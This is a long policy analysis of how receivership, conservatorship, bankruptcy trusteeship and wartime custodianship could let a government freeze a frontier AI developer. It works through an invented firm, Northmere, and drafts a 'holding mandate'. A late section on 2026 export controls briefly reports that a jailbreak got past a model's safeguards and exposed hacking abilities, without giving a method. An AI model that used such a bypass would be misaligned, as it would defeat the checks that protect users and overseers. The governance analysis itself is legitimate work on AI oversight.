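# Receivership and conservatorship as models for a state takeover that winds down AI development

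## What custodians do, and what freezing an AI firm would mean

Receivership and conservatorship are legal arrangements that put an outsider in control of a company in place of its owners and managers. In the United States, regulators use them for failing banks, and judges use them for companies whose managers may be hiding or wasting money. A bankruptcy trustee has a similar role, taking over a company's property to pay its debts. In both world wars, the US government also appointed an official to take charge of enemy-owned businesses. None of these arrangements requires the government to buy the company. "Custodian" is a useful general word for whoever takes control.

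A government that wanted to stop a private company from developing more capable AI might use the same kind of tool. It would put a custodian in charge, halt the research and secure what the company had built, without continuing the project itself. Legislators and judges designed the existing forms for other purposes, so a lot depends on who can appoint a custodian, on what grounds, and with what instructions.

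### Why the law allows it

Normally a company's owners choose its directors, and the directors choose its managers. Most exceptions apply when leaving those people in charge would endanger someone else's claim on the company.

Banks are the clearest case. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they have a reason to gamble with their depositors' money. The federal government insures most of those deposits, and if bank failures drained the insurance fund, Congress would have to cover the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009) gives this threat to public money as one reason failed banks go through a separate regime instead of ordinary bankruptcy. Under that regime, regulators can seize a bank without notice or a hearing.

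Fraud is a different reason to appoint a custodian, since a manager who has stolen from investors can also hide the remaining assets. In wartime, a government may put a business under a custodian because it is concerned about the owner's nationality, even if the business is sound.

### The forms of custody

A conservator keeps a firm operating to restore it to health. The best-known American example involves Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two privately owned companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In 2008 they together owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of home loans. When the housing slump wrecked their finances, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship with the consent of their boards. FHFA's *Conservatorship* page explains that the agency holds the powers of the managers, boards and shareholders while the companies stay in business.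 FHFA hands some decisions back to the boards and managers but keeps the final say over everything.

A receiver takes over a firm's property and, if the firm is a bank, liquidates it or transfers its business to someone else. If a small bank fails because it lent heavily to property developers who can't repay, the agency that chartered it closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC takes possession of the premises, records and loans, moves the deposits to a healthy bank if it can find one, sells what remains and pays the creditors, with shareholders last in line. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, the agency must maximize the return on the assets and minimize the loss to the insurance fund. The FDIC can also act as a conservator, but another regulator has appointed it to that role only twice, and both times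 the regulator was a savings-bank supervisor that Congress has since abolished.

A bankruptcy trustee does similar work for ordinary companies, under court supervision. When a company files for liquidation under chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, the U.S. trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints an impartial case trustee, according to Justia's *The Role of the Case Trustee in Chapter 7*. The case trustee must "collect and reduce to money" the company's property, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Duties of trustee*. Trustees are rare in chapter 11, which is for companies that hope to reorganise and survive. Justia's *Appointment or Election of a Case Trustee in Chapter 11* lists the usual grounds for appointing one as fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, though a judge can also order one in the interest of creditors and shareholders.

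The furniture maker's estate is all the property and rights that pass under the trustee's control. The U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary* includes property that somebody else is holding, such as a saw on loan to another workshop. The company is a going concern if it is still operating and a buyer would value it as a working business. With its carpenters, order book and name, it may fetch far more than the saws and timber would at auction.

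Judges can also appoint receivers outside bankruptcy. If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, sues an investment manager who appears to be moving clients' money abroad, it can ask the court for a receiver and suggest names, but the judge chooses, and the receiver answers to the judge. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, judges typically appoint a receiver when there is a danger that someone will lose, conceal or squander the property. The National Law Review also lists disputes between shareholders and between debtors and creditors as settings for receivership. It notes that the receiver's powers come mainly from the wording of the court's order, which on paper makes this the most adjustable of the forms.

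The wartime version dates from 1917, when Congress let the President appoint an Alien Property Custodian. Under the U.S. Code's *Alien Property Custodian; general powers and duties*, the Custodian was to "hold, administer, and account for" enemy property in the United States. Even a highly profitable business, such as a German-owned chemical works in New Jersey, could qualify. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9193* (1942) went further and let the Custodian direct, manage, supervise or control such businesses, or "vest" them, meaning take ownership of them for the United States.

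A monitor is much milder than a custodian because managers stay in charge. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, told federal prosecutors that a monitor should be independent of both the company and the government, and should check whether the company is keeping the promises it made to settle a criminal case. Managers can reject the monitor's advice, although the government will hear about it and may count it against them. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, has since tightened the terms on which prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division can impose a monitor, capping hourly rates and requiring the division to approve a budget.

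| Form | Who appoints | What triggers it | Duty | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank receiver | The agency that chartered the bank; in some cases the FDIC appoints itself | Insolvency, very low capital, or inability to pay out withdrawals | Sell or transfer the bank's business for the best return; pay creditors | Courts, in limited circumstances; no other agency directs the receiver |
| Conservator | A regulator | Serious financial trouble | Keep the firm running and restore it to soundness | Courts, within narrow limits; a bank also keeps its usual regulator |
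| Bankruptcy trustee | The U.S. trustee; in chapter 11, only after a judge orders it | A bankruptcy petition by the company or its creditors; in chapter 11, also cause such as fraud | In chapter 7, turn the estate into money for creditors | The bankruptcy court and the U.S. trustee |
| Court-appointed receiver | A judge, often at a regulator's request | Danger that property will disappear or lose its value | Whatever the court's order sets, usually to protect, manage and distribute assets | The judge who made the appointment |
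| Wartime custodian | The President | Enemy ownership, and from 1942 some other foreign ownership | Hold the property, administer it and account for it | The President; claimants who are not enemies can sue in federal court |
| Monitor | In a federal criminal settlement, the company nominates and the Justice Department approves | A risk that the company will repeat its misconduct | Watch, recommend and report | The Justice Department |

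A government in a hurry would want to take control of a firm without a prior hearing and with little interference from judges. Bank regulators have that power, but only for banks and in circumstances that Congress specified. A court-appointed receiver could in principle take over almost any kind of company, but a judge has to approve the appointment first and supervise the receiver afterwards.

The duties differ as well. Most of these custodians must preserve or recover money for someone. The wartime custodian's basic instruction was looser, to hold property and account for it, which required neither reviving the business nor selling it. Under the U.S. Code's *Claims to property transferred to custodian*, a claimant who was not an enemy could ask the President to return property after it was taken or go to a federal district court, but the government kept the property until the case ended.

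### What there is to take at an AI firm

A bank is mostly a set of legal claims, and whoever controls the records controls the bank. An AI developer is an odder mixture.

An AI developer's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. These are computer files, so a thief can copy the model and leave the original untouched. The developer also has code, including the software for training models, and records of which experiments worked. Some of its data may have been bought or made at great expense. A custodian can take legal possession of all this without knowing whether a copy exists elsewhere.

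AI firms commonly rent chips in data centres owned by other companies, so the estate would include a lease but not the machines. The weights stored on those machines would still be part of the estate, which includes the firm's property even when someone else holds it, but the custodian would need the data centre owner's cooperation to reach them.

The staff are not property, so they can resign, and the best of them could rebuild much of the work at a competitor. Customers can also leave, or they may depend on the model so heavily that switching it off would hurt people who had no part in the dispute.

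It helps to have a specific firm in mind. Northmere is an invented company, and all its figures are invented. It has 3,000 staff and leases three data-centre sites. One training run is under way, meaning that thousands of chips are working for months to produce its next model. One finished model is serving the public, which is to say answering users' requests. The monthly accounts look like this:

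| Northmere (invented), per month | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.0 |
| Research computing | 0.7 |
| Serving | 0.5 |
| Staff and other items | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.5 |

Investors cover the loss because they expect the next model to earn much more than the current one. As long as they keep investing, Northmere pays every bill on time.

### Run it, freeze it or wind it up

A state could take control of Northmere for different purposes, and people who talk about "taking over" an AI company don't always say which they mean.

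The state could want to run the project. The training run would continue with the same researchers, and officials would decide what the finished model is for. This would be nationalisation in substance, even if the shares never changed hands. The state would also have to replace the $0.5 billion a month that investors used to supply.

The state could want to freeze the firm, which means stopping the training run and the research, and keeping the models, code and equipment secure and unused for development. The firm could keep serving its existing model to the public, because that is separate from training a new one. Without the research computing bill, Northmere would take in $1.0 billion a month and spend $0.8 billion, leaving a surplus of $0.2 billion. That assumes the customers stay and the custodian can get out of the research leases. If it can't get out of the leases, the firm would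 go on losing $0.5 billion a month. Switching off the public model as well would remove all the revenue and leave $0.3 billion a month in staff and other costs, plus the cost of any leases the custodian couldn't end.

The state could instead want to wind the firm up, which means selling what it owns, paying its creditors and closing it. Receivers and trustees know how to do this, but they could easily close the company without ending its AI development. The most likely buyer for Northmere's weights, code and research team is another AI developer. A custodian with a duty to get the best price would have good reason to sell to that buyer, and the training run could start again under a different name. Destroying the weights would prevent that, but it would also destroy the asset the creditors most want sold.

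Running an AI firm and freezing it, by contrast, require nearly the same powers. A custodian with the full authority of Northmere's managers, board and shareholders could order the training run to stop on Monday and resume on Tuesday. The custodian's instructions therefore have to prevent a freeze from turning into a government AI project, which is why the choice between preserving, liquidating and simply holding a firm matters so much.

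### The trouble with a thriving firm

The hardest part of the analogy is what triggers a takeover. In peacetime, custodians mostly take over firms because of insolvency or fraud. Northmere is solvent and, we assume, honest. The case for taking it over would be that its next model might be dangerous to people outside the firm.

This changes the owners' position. When a bank fails, its shareholders are paid only after every depositor and creditor and usually get nothing, so the seizure takes little from them that they hadn't already lost. Northmere's investors would lose something valuable, and they would have the motive and the money to fight in court.

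Danger is also harder to measure than insolvency. US regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity (roughly, the owners' money left in the bank) falls to 2 percent or less of its total assets. An official who wanted to seize Northmere would have no comparable ratio and would have to defend a judgement about what an unfinished model might do. Deciding when to end custody would be hard too. A bank's custodian is finished once the bank is sound again or sold, but a model that is dangerous today may be just as dangerous in ten years.

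Since 1991 the FDIC has been able to close a bank for conduct as well as for lack of capital. Grounds include operating in an unsafe or unsound manner, concealing records, and wilfully violating a cease-and-desist order. These grounds seem closer to what an AI case would need, although they still protect depositors and the insurance fund. The wartime custodian is closer in another way, since he could take over financially healthy businesses. Roosevelt's order even covered businesses with ties to foreign countries that were not enemies, if the Custodian certified that stepping in was necessary in the national interest. But the power depended on foreign nationality and on a war. Neither law covers an American-owned AI developer in peacetime.

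Northmere's solvency also depends on investors who are paying for the next model. If the government announced that there would be no next model, they might stop paying within days. The takeover could then make a thriving firm insolvent, and creditors with little interest in AI safety would gain a say in what happened to the weights.

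## Choosing the custodian's instructions: preserve, liquidate or hold

How much say those creditors would get depends on the custodian's instructions. A useful model is the law Congress passed in 2008, less than two months before FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Under that law, FHFA can restore a company or liquidate it. The law does not list holding a company in its current state as an option, though some judges have read it loosely enough that this might be possible.

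### The conservator's "may" and the receiver's "shall"

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, FHFA has mostly the same powers whether it acts as conservator or receiver. It immediately takes over all the company's rights and powers, and those that shareholders, directors and officers have in relation to the company. It may run the business, collect money due to the company, preserve the assets, hire outside help, issue subpoenas, and sell the assets of a company in default without anyone's consent. It may also let existing officers keep doing particular jobs.

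A conservator "may" take action necessary to put the company in a "sound and solvent condition" and appropriate to carry on its business and "preserve and conserve" its assets. A receiver "shall place the regulated entity in liquidation" and turn its assets into money. The receiver must liquidate the company but can decide how, and can move assets into a temporary successor company.

FHFA's director must appoint the agency as receiver if a company's debts have exceeded its assets for 60 days, or if the company has generally failed to pay its debts for that long. The appointment immediately ends the conservatorship and leaves shareholders and creditors with only their claims for payment.

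Congress copied the conservator's powers almost word for word from a 1989 law about the FDIC, as Judge Brown of the federal appeals court in Washington pointed out in a dissent discussed below. The FDIC's duties are more explicitly about money. Brown cited a bank conservator's legal duty to minimise the bank's losses. As receiver, the FDIC has to maximise returns, and since 1991 a least-cost rule has also required it to choose the option that costs the insurance fund least, unless it simply liquidates the bank. According to *Managing the Crisis* (1998), the FDIC's history of the bank failures of the 1980s and early 1990s, officials comparing bids can't consider other policy goals.

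### Conservatorship on the way to a sale

The FDIC has hardly any experience restoring banks to financial health as their conservator, and it can decline that role if a state or national bank regulator offers it.

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) had far more practice. Congress created it in August 1989 as a temporary agency to clean up after hundreds of savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, collapsed. It started with 262 thrifts already in conservatorship. By the end of 1990 it had taken control of 531 and resolved 352 of them, according to *Performance Assessment to Date* (1991) by GAO, Congress's auditor. It eventually resolved 747 thrifts.

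The RTC's conservators kept the thrifts open but limited their growth, cut back new lending, ended speculative activities, stopped paying above-market interest on deposits, and sold assets. Savers could still withdraw their money, but a property developer seeking a construction loan would probably have had to go elsewhere.

The RTC did this to make the thrifts cheaper to sell or close, though it looks a lot like freezing an AI firm while the firm goes on serving its customers. Conservatorship was a stage in getting rid of the thrift. The RTC usually set up one receivership at the start of the conservatorship or during it, and put the thrift into another at the end.

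That stage often lasted a long time, partly because Congress paid for the clean-up in instalments. From April 1992 to December 1993 the RTC didn't have enough money to resolve any more thrifts. In *Failed Thrifts* (1990), GAO also found that the agents in charge had too little guidance on how to run and shrink a thrift, and that turnover among them was high.

The RTC's legal goals also conflicted. Congress wanted it to get the best return, avoid depressing local property markets, and make housing available to people with low and moderate incomes. A quick sale might bring in the most money but still push down local prices. RTC officials also had to sell quickly without seeming to "dump" property too cheaply. According to the FDIC, the statutory language on this point led to slow sales and growing inventories until Congress amended it in 1991.

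### Does a conservator have to preserve the company?

In 2012 FHFA agreed to hand almost all of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits to the Treasury, and shareholders sued. Courts can't restrain FHFA when it acts within its powers as conservator, so the shareholders had to show that it had exceeded them. They argued that a conservator has to conserve the companies it controls, and that FHFA was in effect liquidating them.

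In the D.C. Circuit's *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (2017), two of the three judges disagreed, largely because of the statute's wording. Congress had written "may" for the conservator and "shall" for the receiver, which the judges read as a deliberate choice not to give the conservator an order. Congress also had not written that a conservator "may only" act to make a company sound. The judges concluded that FHFA could preserve the companies and return them to private control, but had no duty to do so that a court could enforce.

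The judges added that even a duty to preserve assets wouldn't oblige FHFA to bring back the old business. Congress had provided for reorganising companies as well as rehabilitating them. It had also allowed a conservatorship to end in receivership, so a conservator must be able to prepare for liquidation. FHFA could take a "wait-and-see" view while it kept the companies afloat, and its motives were irrelevant. The judges also relied on a provision that allows any authorised action "in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". They thought the agency's interests could include those of the taxpaying public.

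Brown thought this gave FHFA unlimited discretion up to the moment of formal liquidation. In her reading, Congress wrote "may" because conservators sometimes fail and an honest failure shouldn't be illegal, but that didn't entitle a conservator to undermine the company on purpose. She thought FHFA had to pick one role and stick to it, because there is "no such thing as a hybrid conservator-receiver". She also pointed out that "conservator" is an old legal term for someone who looks after a person or company unable to protect itself, and that Congress had given no clear sign of wanting to change its meaning. As for the agency's own interests, she thought Congress had only allowed FHFA to make deals that would otherwise be a conflict of interest.

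Brown's view seems closer to what most people would expect a conservator to do. But the contrast between "may" and "shall" is hard to dismiss, and Congress could easily have written a stricter duty.

All nine justices sided with FHFA on this question in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), but they didn't simply adopt the appeals court's reading. Justice Alito wrote that a conservator's actions "must be" necessary to make the company sound and solvent, and appropriate to carry on its business. A conservator's mission is to rehabilitate the company, but FHFA, unusually, can choose a form of rehabilitation that is worse for the company and better for the public. The justices thought FHFA could reasonably have concluded that its deal with the Treasury would help people who rely on a stable mortgage market.

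The shareholders had also called the deal a step towards liquidation. Alito answered that nothing had stopped the companies from "operating at full steam", and that they had bought at least 11 million mortgages between 2012 and 2016. The D.C. Circuit had cited the same figure for the same point. FHFA won in both courts on the question of its powers as conservator partly because the companies had kept doing business, which makes the rulings harder to cite in support of a freeze.

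### Both sets of instructions at Northmere

FHFA's powers cover Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the federal home loan banks, not AI developers. But suppose Congress copied the statute's text, replaced the housing companies with AI developers, and gave the powers to a new agency.

A conservator trying to preserve Northmere would have good reasons to finish the training run. The investors who cover its losses are paying for the next model, and many of the researchers are there to build it. The model already on sale also becomes less attractive each time a competitor releases a better one.

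The conservator could also make a financial case for stopping. A freeze that kept the customers and shed the research leases would give Northmere its $0.2 billion monthly surplus, which sounds like a "sound and solvent condition" but might not last. If revenue and serving costs both fell by 5 percent a month as the model aged, while staff and other items still cost $0.3 billion a month, Northmere would be losing money again after about ten months. Cutting staff would buy more time, but eventually the conservator would have to resume training, find a subsidy or give up.

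Under the 60-day rule, if Northmere stopped paying its debts for that long, the agency would have to become its receiver, and a receiver has to liquidate. If a freeze ran out of money, the government could therefore end up selling the weights to another developer.

Suppose a rival developer offers $20 billion for the weights, code and research records, and plans to continue the training run. A cloud company offers $4 billion to run the existing model and promises never to train another. Officials bound by something like the FDIC's least-cost rule couldn't choose the cloud company on safety grounds. Even without that rule, a receiver has to raise money from the assets, which it can't do by locking the weights in a vault.

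### Would the loose reading already allow a freeze?

Conservatorship law would probably allow a short freeze that left the public model running. The conservator could stop the training run and announce that the agency was waiting to learn whether the next model was safe to build. The D.C. Circuit accepted waiting. The Supreme Court let FHFA reject a strategy that depended on speculative forecasts of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's earnings, and a forecast for an unfinished AI model would be at least as speculative. The RTC also cut back new lending at hundreds of thrifts in conservatorship.

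An indefinite freeze is harder to defend as rehabilitation, even rehabilitation for the public's benefit, if nobody intends Northmere ever to resume its research. While customers keep paying, a government lawyer could reasonably argue that Northmere's business is selling access to a model, and that this business would continue. But if the custodian also switched off the public model, there would be no continuing business, and a judge might well agree with the owners that the company was winding down.

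The public-interest argument also depends on which agency is in charge. The Supreme Court read the interests of "the Agency" to include those of the public FHFA serves. By that reasoning, an agency responsible for preventing AI disasters could argue that a freeze was in its interests, but one responsible for promoting American technology could use the same wording to justify finishing the training run.

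The more serious problem is that the loose reading would protect a restart as well as a freeze, including a restart ordered by a successor with different politics. Judges who defer to the decision to stop would have the same reason to defer to a decision to restart. The reading in *Perry Capital* might get a freeze through its first lawsuit, but it wouldn't ensure that the freeze lasts.

A lasting freeze therefore needs a different instruction. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover AI developers anyway, so it would gain little by copying the housing law's wording and hoping that judges interpret it broadly.

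### What a holding mandate would contain

A holding mandate would order the custodian to keep the firm's assets secure and its development stopped, without restoring the firm or liquidating it. The wartime custodian's duty to "hold, administer, and account for" property comes close, but "administer" could easily include running the research. A mandate for an AI firm would have to be more specific. The clauses might look like this:

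| Clause | Discretion it removes |
|---|---|
| The custodian shall keep the assets secure and development stopped. | Deciding to restore or liquidate the firm instead |
| The custodian shall not use the firm's assets to make AI models more capable, or let anyone else do so. | Finishing the current training run, or starting another |
| The custodian shall not sell, license or share the weights, training code or research records, even with another government agency. | Accepting the best offer, or lending the models to the military |
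| The custodian shall keep serving the finished model unless that endangers the public or the security of the weights. | Cutting off customers to save trouble |
| Security comes first, then the stop, then value for creditors and owners. | Accepting a security risk for a better return |
| The Treasury shall cover any shortfall, and insolvency shall not lead to liquidation. | Restarting research or selling assets because cash has run out |
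| Only a new act of Congress can end the mandate. | Declaring the danger over when that becomes convenient |
| An official outside the custodian's agency may sue to enforce these duties. | Quietly ignoring them |

The ban on development would need an exception. If someone discovered a way to make Northmere's public model reveal customers' private data, fixing the flaw might take further training. A flat ban would force the custodian to leave the flaw or withdraw the model. But a general exception for "maintenance" could grow to cover most of the researchers' previous work. One compromise is to allow each repair only after an outside reviewer has approved it.

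The funding clause would probably be the hardest to get through Congress. The RTC's experience suggests that legislators are reluctant to fund failed companies, and here they would be funding one that the government had stopped from growing. But without the money, the custodian would soon face the same financial pressure as a conservator. The ban on sales would increase the amount needed, because creditors would lose access to the asset most likely to repay them.

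The other clauses depend on the enforcement clause. In *Collins* the Supreme Court agreed that a conservator loses its protection from court orders when it exceeds its powers. An explicit ban would put a restart outside the custodian's powers, so a judge could stop it. But someone has to bring the case, and Northmere's shareholders wouldn't, because they would welcome a restart. Congress would need to give the job of suing to an official who doesn't work for the custodian, and preferably one whom the custodian's boss can't fire.

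A reasonable objection is that these clauses give the custodian too little discretion. Congress gave FHFA broad discretion because nobody in the summer of 2008 knew what the companies would need, and people know even less about what a frozen AI firm might need in five years. Northmere's unfinished model might turn out to be harmless, or useful against a threat from someone else's model. In either case, the custodian could only ask Congress for a new law, which could take months.

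That is a drawback, but only some decisions need such strict treatment. The custodian could still decide how to guard the weights, whom to employ, which leases to end and what to charge customers. It can usually make up for an expensive mistake about a lease, but it may be unable to get back every copy of the weights once it has sold them.

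## Finding legal grounds to take over an AI firm

A holding mandate has no effect until someone has the legal power to appoint the custodian. Bank regulators have many grounds for appointing one, and presidents have various emergency powers that affect AI firms. But no existing US law clearly lets an official take control of a solvent, American-owned AI developer because its next model looks dangerous.

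### What lets a regulator seize a bank

The best-known ground for taking over a bank is lack of capital, which gives the regulator 90 days to close it. Within that time the regulator can, if the FDIC agrees, appoint a conservator instead of a receiver or take some other action. If it chooses some other action, it must also explain in writing why that would work better, and justify the choice again every 90 days.

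The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lists about a dozen other grounds, and several don't depend on a ratio.

| Ground for seizing a bank | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Critically low capital | None, because no law sets minimum capital for AI developers |
| Inability to pay depositors or other creditors | Running out of cash |
| An unsafe or unsound condition | A model that its developer can't control |
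| Concealing records, or refusing to show them to examiners | Hiding a training run or a bad test result |
| Wilfully violating a cease-and-desist order | Continuing a training run after an order to stop |
| Consent of the board or shareholders | The same |

An AI firm's board could plausibly consent to a takeover. The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac consented to conservatorship, and Congress had already protected directors from shareholder lawsuits for agreeing in good faith. Northmere's directors might do the same if their own model frightened them or if the government threatened something worse.

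None of these grounds applies to an AI developer, because the FDIC can only take over banks whose deposits it insures. Even if Northmere shredded its records, the FDIC would have no power over it. AI developers also lack the federal examiners who would notice missing records at a bank.

### The test for financial firms that aren't banks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators had no receivership to put it in, and its ordinary bankruptcy made the financial panic worse. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) filled that gap. For most financial companies, it works like this:

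1. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend a takeover.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and decides whether the company meets the test. Among other things, the company must be in default or in danger of it, its failure under ordinary law must threaten US financial stability, and there must be no viable private rescue.
3. If the company's board objects, a federal judge in Washington has 24 hours to review two findings: that the company is a financial company, and that it is in default or in danger of it. If the judge hasn't ruled by then, the takeover goes ahead.

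Northmere would fail both tests that the judge reviews under Title II. A financial company generally has to earn at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities, and Northmere earns its revenue from a chatbot. It also isn't in danger of default, at least while its investors stay. Dropping the revenue test wouldn't help much, because the FDIC has to liquidate any company it takes into receivership under Title II, which would put the model weights up for sale.

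The procedure is still worth copying because several people have to agree before the government can act, but the court stage takes only a day.

### Could a licence come with seizure attached?

In return for the risk of seizure, banks get a charter that allows them to take deposits, and deposit insurance that persuades savers to trust a small bank they know nothing about. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court considered a case in which a federal regulator had seized a California savings and loan association without a prior hearing. The justices thought that people who had used a federal law to set up their association couldn't then attack the parts of that law that protected the public.

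AI developers have not agreed to possible state custody in exchange for permission to operate. Congress could require this by banning unlicensed training runs above a certain size and making consent to custody a condition of the licence.

Nuclear power provides a precedent. A private company needs a federal licence to run a reactor, and if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revokes it, the agency can immediately retake the nuclear material. In cases of extreme importance to national defence or public safety, the Atomic Energy Act also lets the agency enter and operate the plant before going through the usual procedures, although it must pay for the use. Neither power depends on the company's finances. Because the Act provides for operating the plant, an AI version would need to add the holding mandate's ban on development, but the Act is otherwise closer to the Northmere case than anything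 in banking law.

The main legal objection is that training a model isn't a government privilege. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the government could make raisin growers give up part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest, because selling raisins was not a special government benefit. But the justices distinguished an earlier case in which pesticide makers had to hand over safety data in return for permission to sell a hazardous product. Much would depend on whether judges thought a frontier model was more like an ordinary product such as raisins or a hazardous one such as pesticide.

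Congress could strengthen the bargain by offering licensed developers something valuable. Nuclear operators, for example, get a legal cap on their liability for accidents.

A developer could also refuse the licence. It would then have to stop its large training runs, which is much of what a freeze is meant to achieve. But the weights would stay with managers who had just lost their main project.

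### What a president could do without a new law

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, asked whether the government could track and license advanced AI under existing laws. Their short answer was "no", though they found several laws that could be used for part of this. Those laws are even less suitable for taking custody of a firm, which is a bigger step than licensing.

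The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President require companies to fill government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might try to stall Northmere's training run by allocating its rented chips to other work. But Northmere's managers would still run the company and hold the weights, and they could reasonably argue that Congress meant the Act to increase production. Opponents of the Biden administration made that argument in 2024 about an order requiring AI developers to report on their training and safety tests. Bullock and colleagues thought the argument legally dubious in that case, but it would be stronger against an order to stop production.

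In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite purpose, to force Anthropic to drop limits on the military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic was already supplying the military but, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

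The Selective Service Act has a similar problem. It still allows a president to seize a plant that refuses certain military orders, but only to produce what the government ordered.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to stopping a firm's work than to taking the firm over. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the President can block property in which a foreigner has an interest. If a foreign government's investment fund owned part of Northmere, that might be enough of a connection to try using the Act. But blocking doesn't put anyone in charge. The owners keep their property and nobody may deal in it without the Treasury's permission, so payroll and security could stop along with the research. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok persuade judges to halt the first Trump administration's attempt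 to ban it in 2020. Northmere's lawyers would surely argue that the exemption covers model weights.

A president could also invoke section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, a law written for radio. In a national emergency, it lets the president seize or shut down electronic devices, which Bullock and colleagues thought might include computers and servers. They thought a president was unlikely to use it.

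If none of these laws fits, a president might order a takeover anyway and claim that the emergency justified it. Truman tried this in April 1952. Facing a steel strike during the Korean War, he had the Commerce Secretary seize most of the country's steel mills, and told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the order needed a basis in an act of Congress or the Constitution and had none.

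Some laws did allow seizures at the time, including the Defense Production Act itself, which let the government requisition property. The government admitted that it hadn't met these laws' conditions, and complained that the Act's procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953.

Several of the justices also gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 to leave a general seizure power out of a law about strikes. If Congress passed a law that let officials halt dangerous AI models but not take control of the company, Northmere could argue that Congress had decided against seizure. A president who seized the company anyway might then be in a weaker position than if the law had never passed.

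### The June 2026 export controls

In 2026, the US government got two AI models switched off without taking over the company. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own employees. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed for a smaller group of users.

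Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that the company had 90 minutes to do it. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak that could get past Fable's safeguards and expose its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

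The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Under these rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a 2018 provision for interim controls on emerging technologies.

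Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful. The letter covered the models themselves, and the essay pointed out that the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access alone to controlled technology doesn't count as releasing it. The controls ended too soon for this to matter much. Commerce first restored access to Mythos 5 for named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

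The order froze the use of two finished models for less than three weeks. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, and its managers kept control of the company, the code and the weights. The order as Anthropic described it didn't ban training, so the company was free to start training a successor that same weekend, though losing access to the newest models may well have slowed some of the research, especially for foreign staff.

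The episode does show that the government can act very quickly when a company cooperates. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Here Anthropic was the chokepoint, because it could switch the models off for everyone and chose to obey. The government would have a much harder time with a company that had lost a copy of its weights or wanted to resist.

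OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, called the result a de facto licensing scheme. If so, the scheme had no published standards and applied to release but not research.

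### Who wants to take AI firms over, and why

Most people who propose taking over AI companies want the development to continue. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the think tank New Consensus, comes closest to a receivership. It would take over failed "systemically important" technology companies and turn them into public utilities, paid for by a levy on the industry. Shareholders would not be compensated for inflated growth projections. The act aims to prevent a fire sale to a monopolist or a foreign adversary, which a freeze would also need to prevent. However, the act would apply only after a company had failed financially.

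In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) also make a takeover depend on financial trouble. They would turn each company's research side into something like a national laboratory and run its computing like a water or power utility. They think a public owner could limit training based on the costs and benefits of that training. That might mean fewer training runs, but the laboratories' purpose would still be to build better models.

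Other proposals are about ownership. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public half of every "systemically important" AI company, from chip makers to developers, and pay Americans an annual dividend. The Trump administration has also discussed taking stakes in AI companies. According to the American Action Forum, it has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies in other industries, using the Defense Production Act among other tools.

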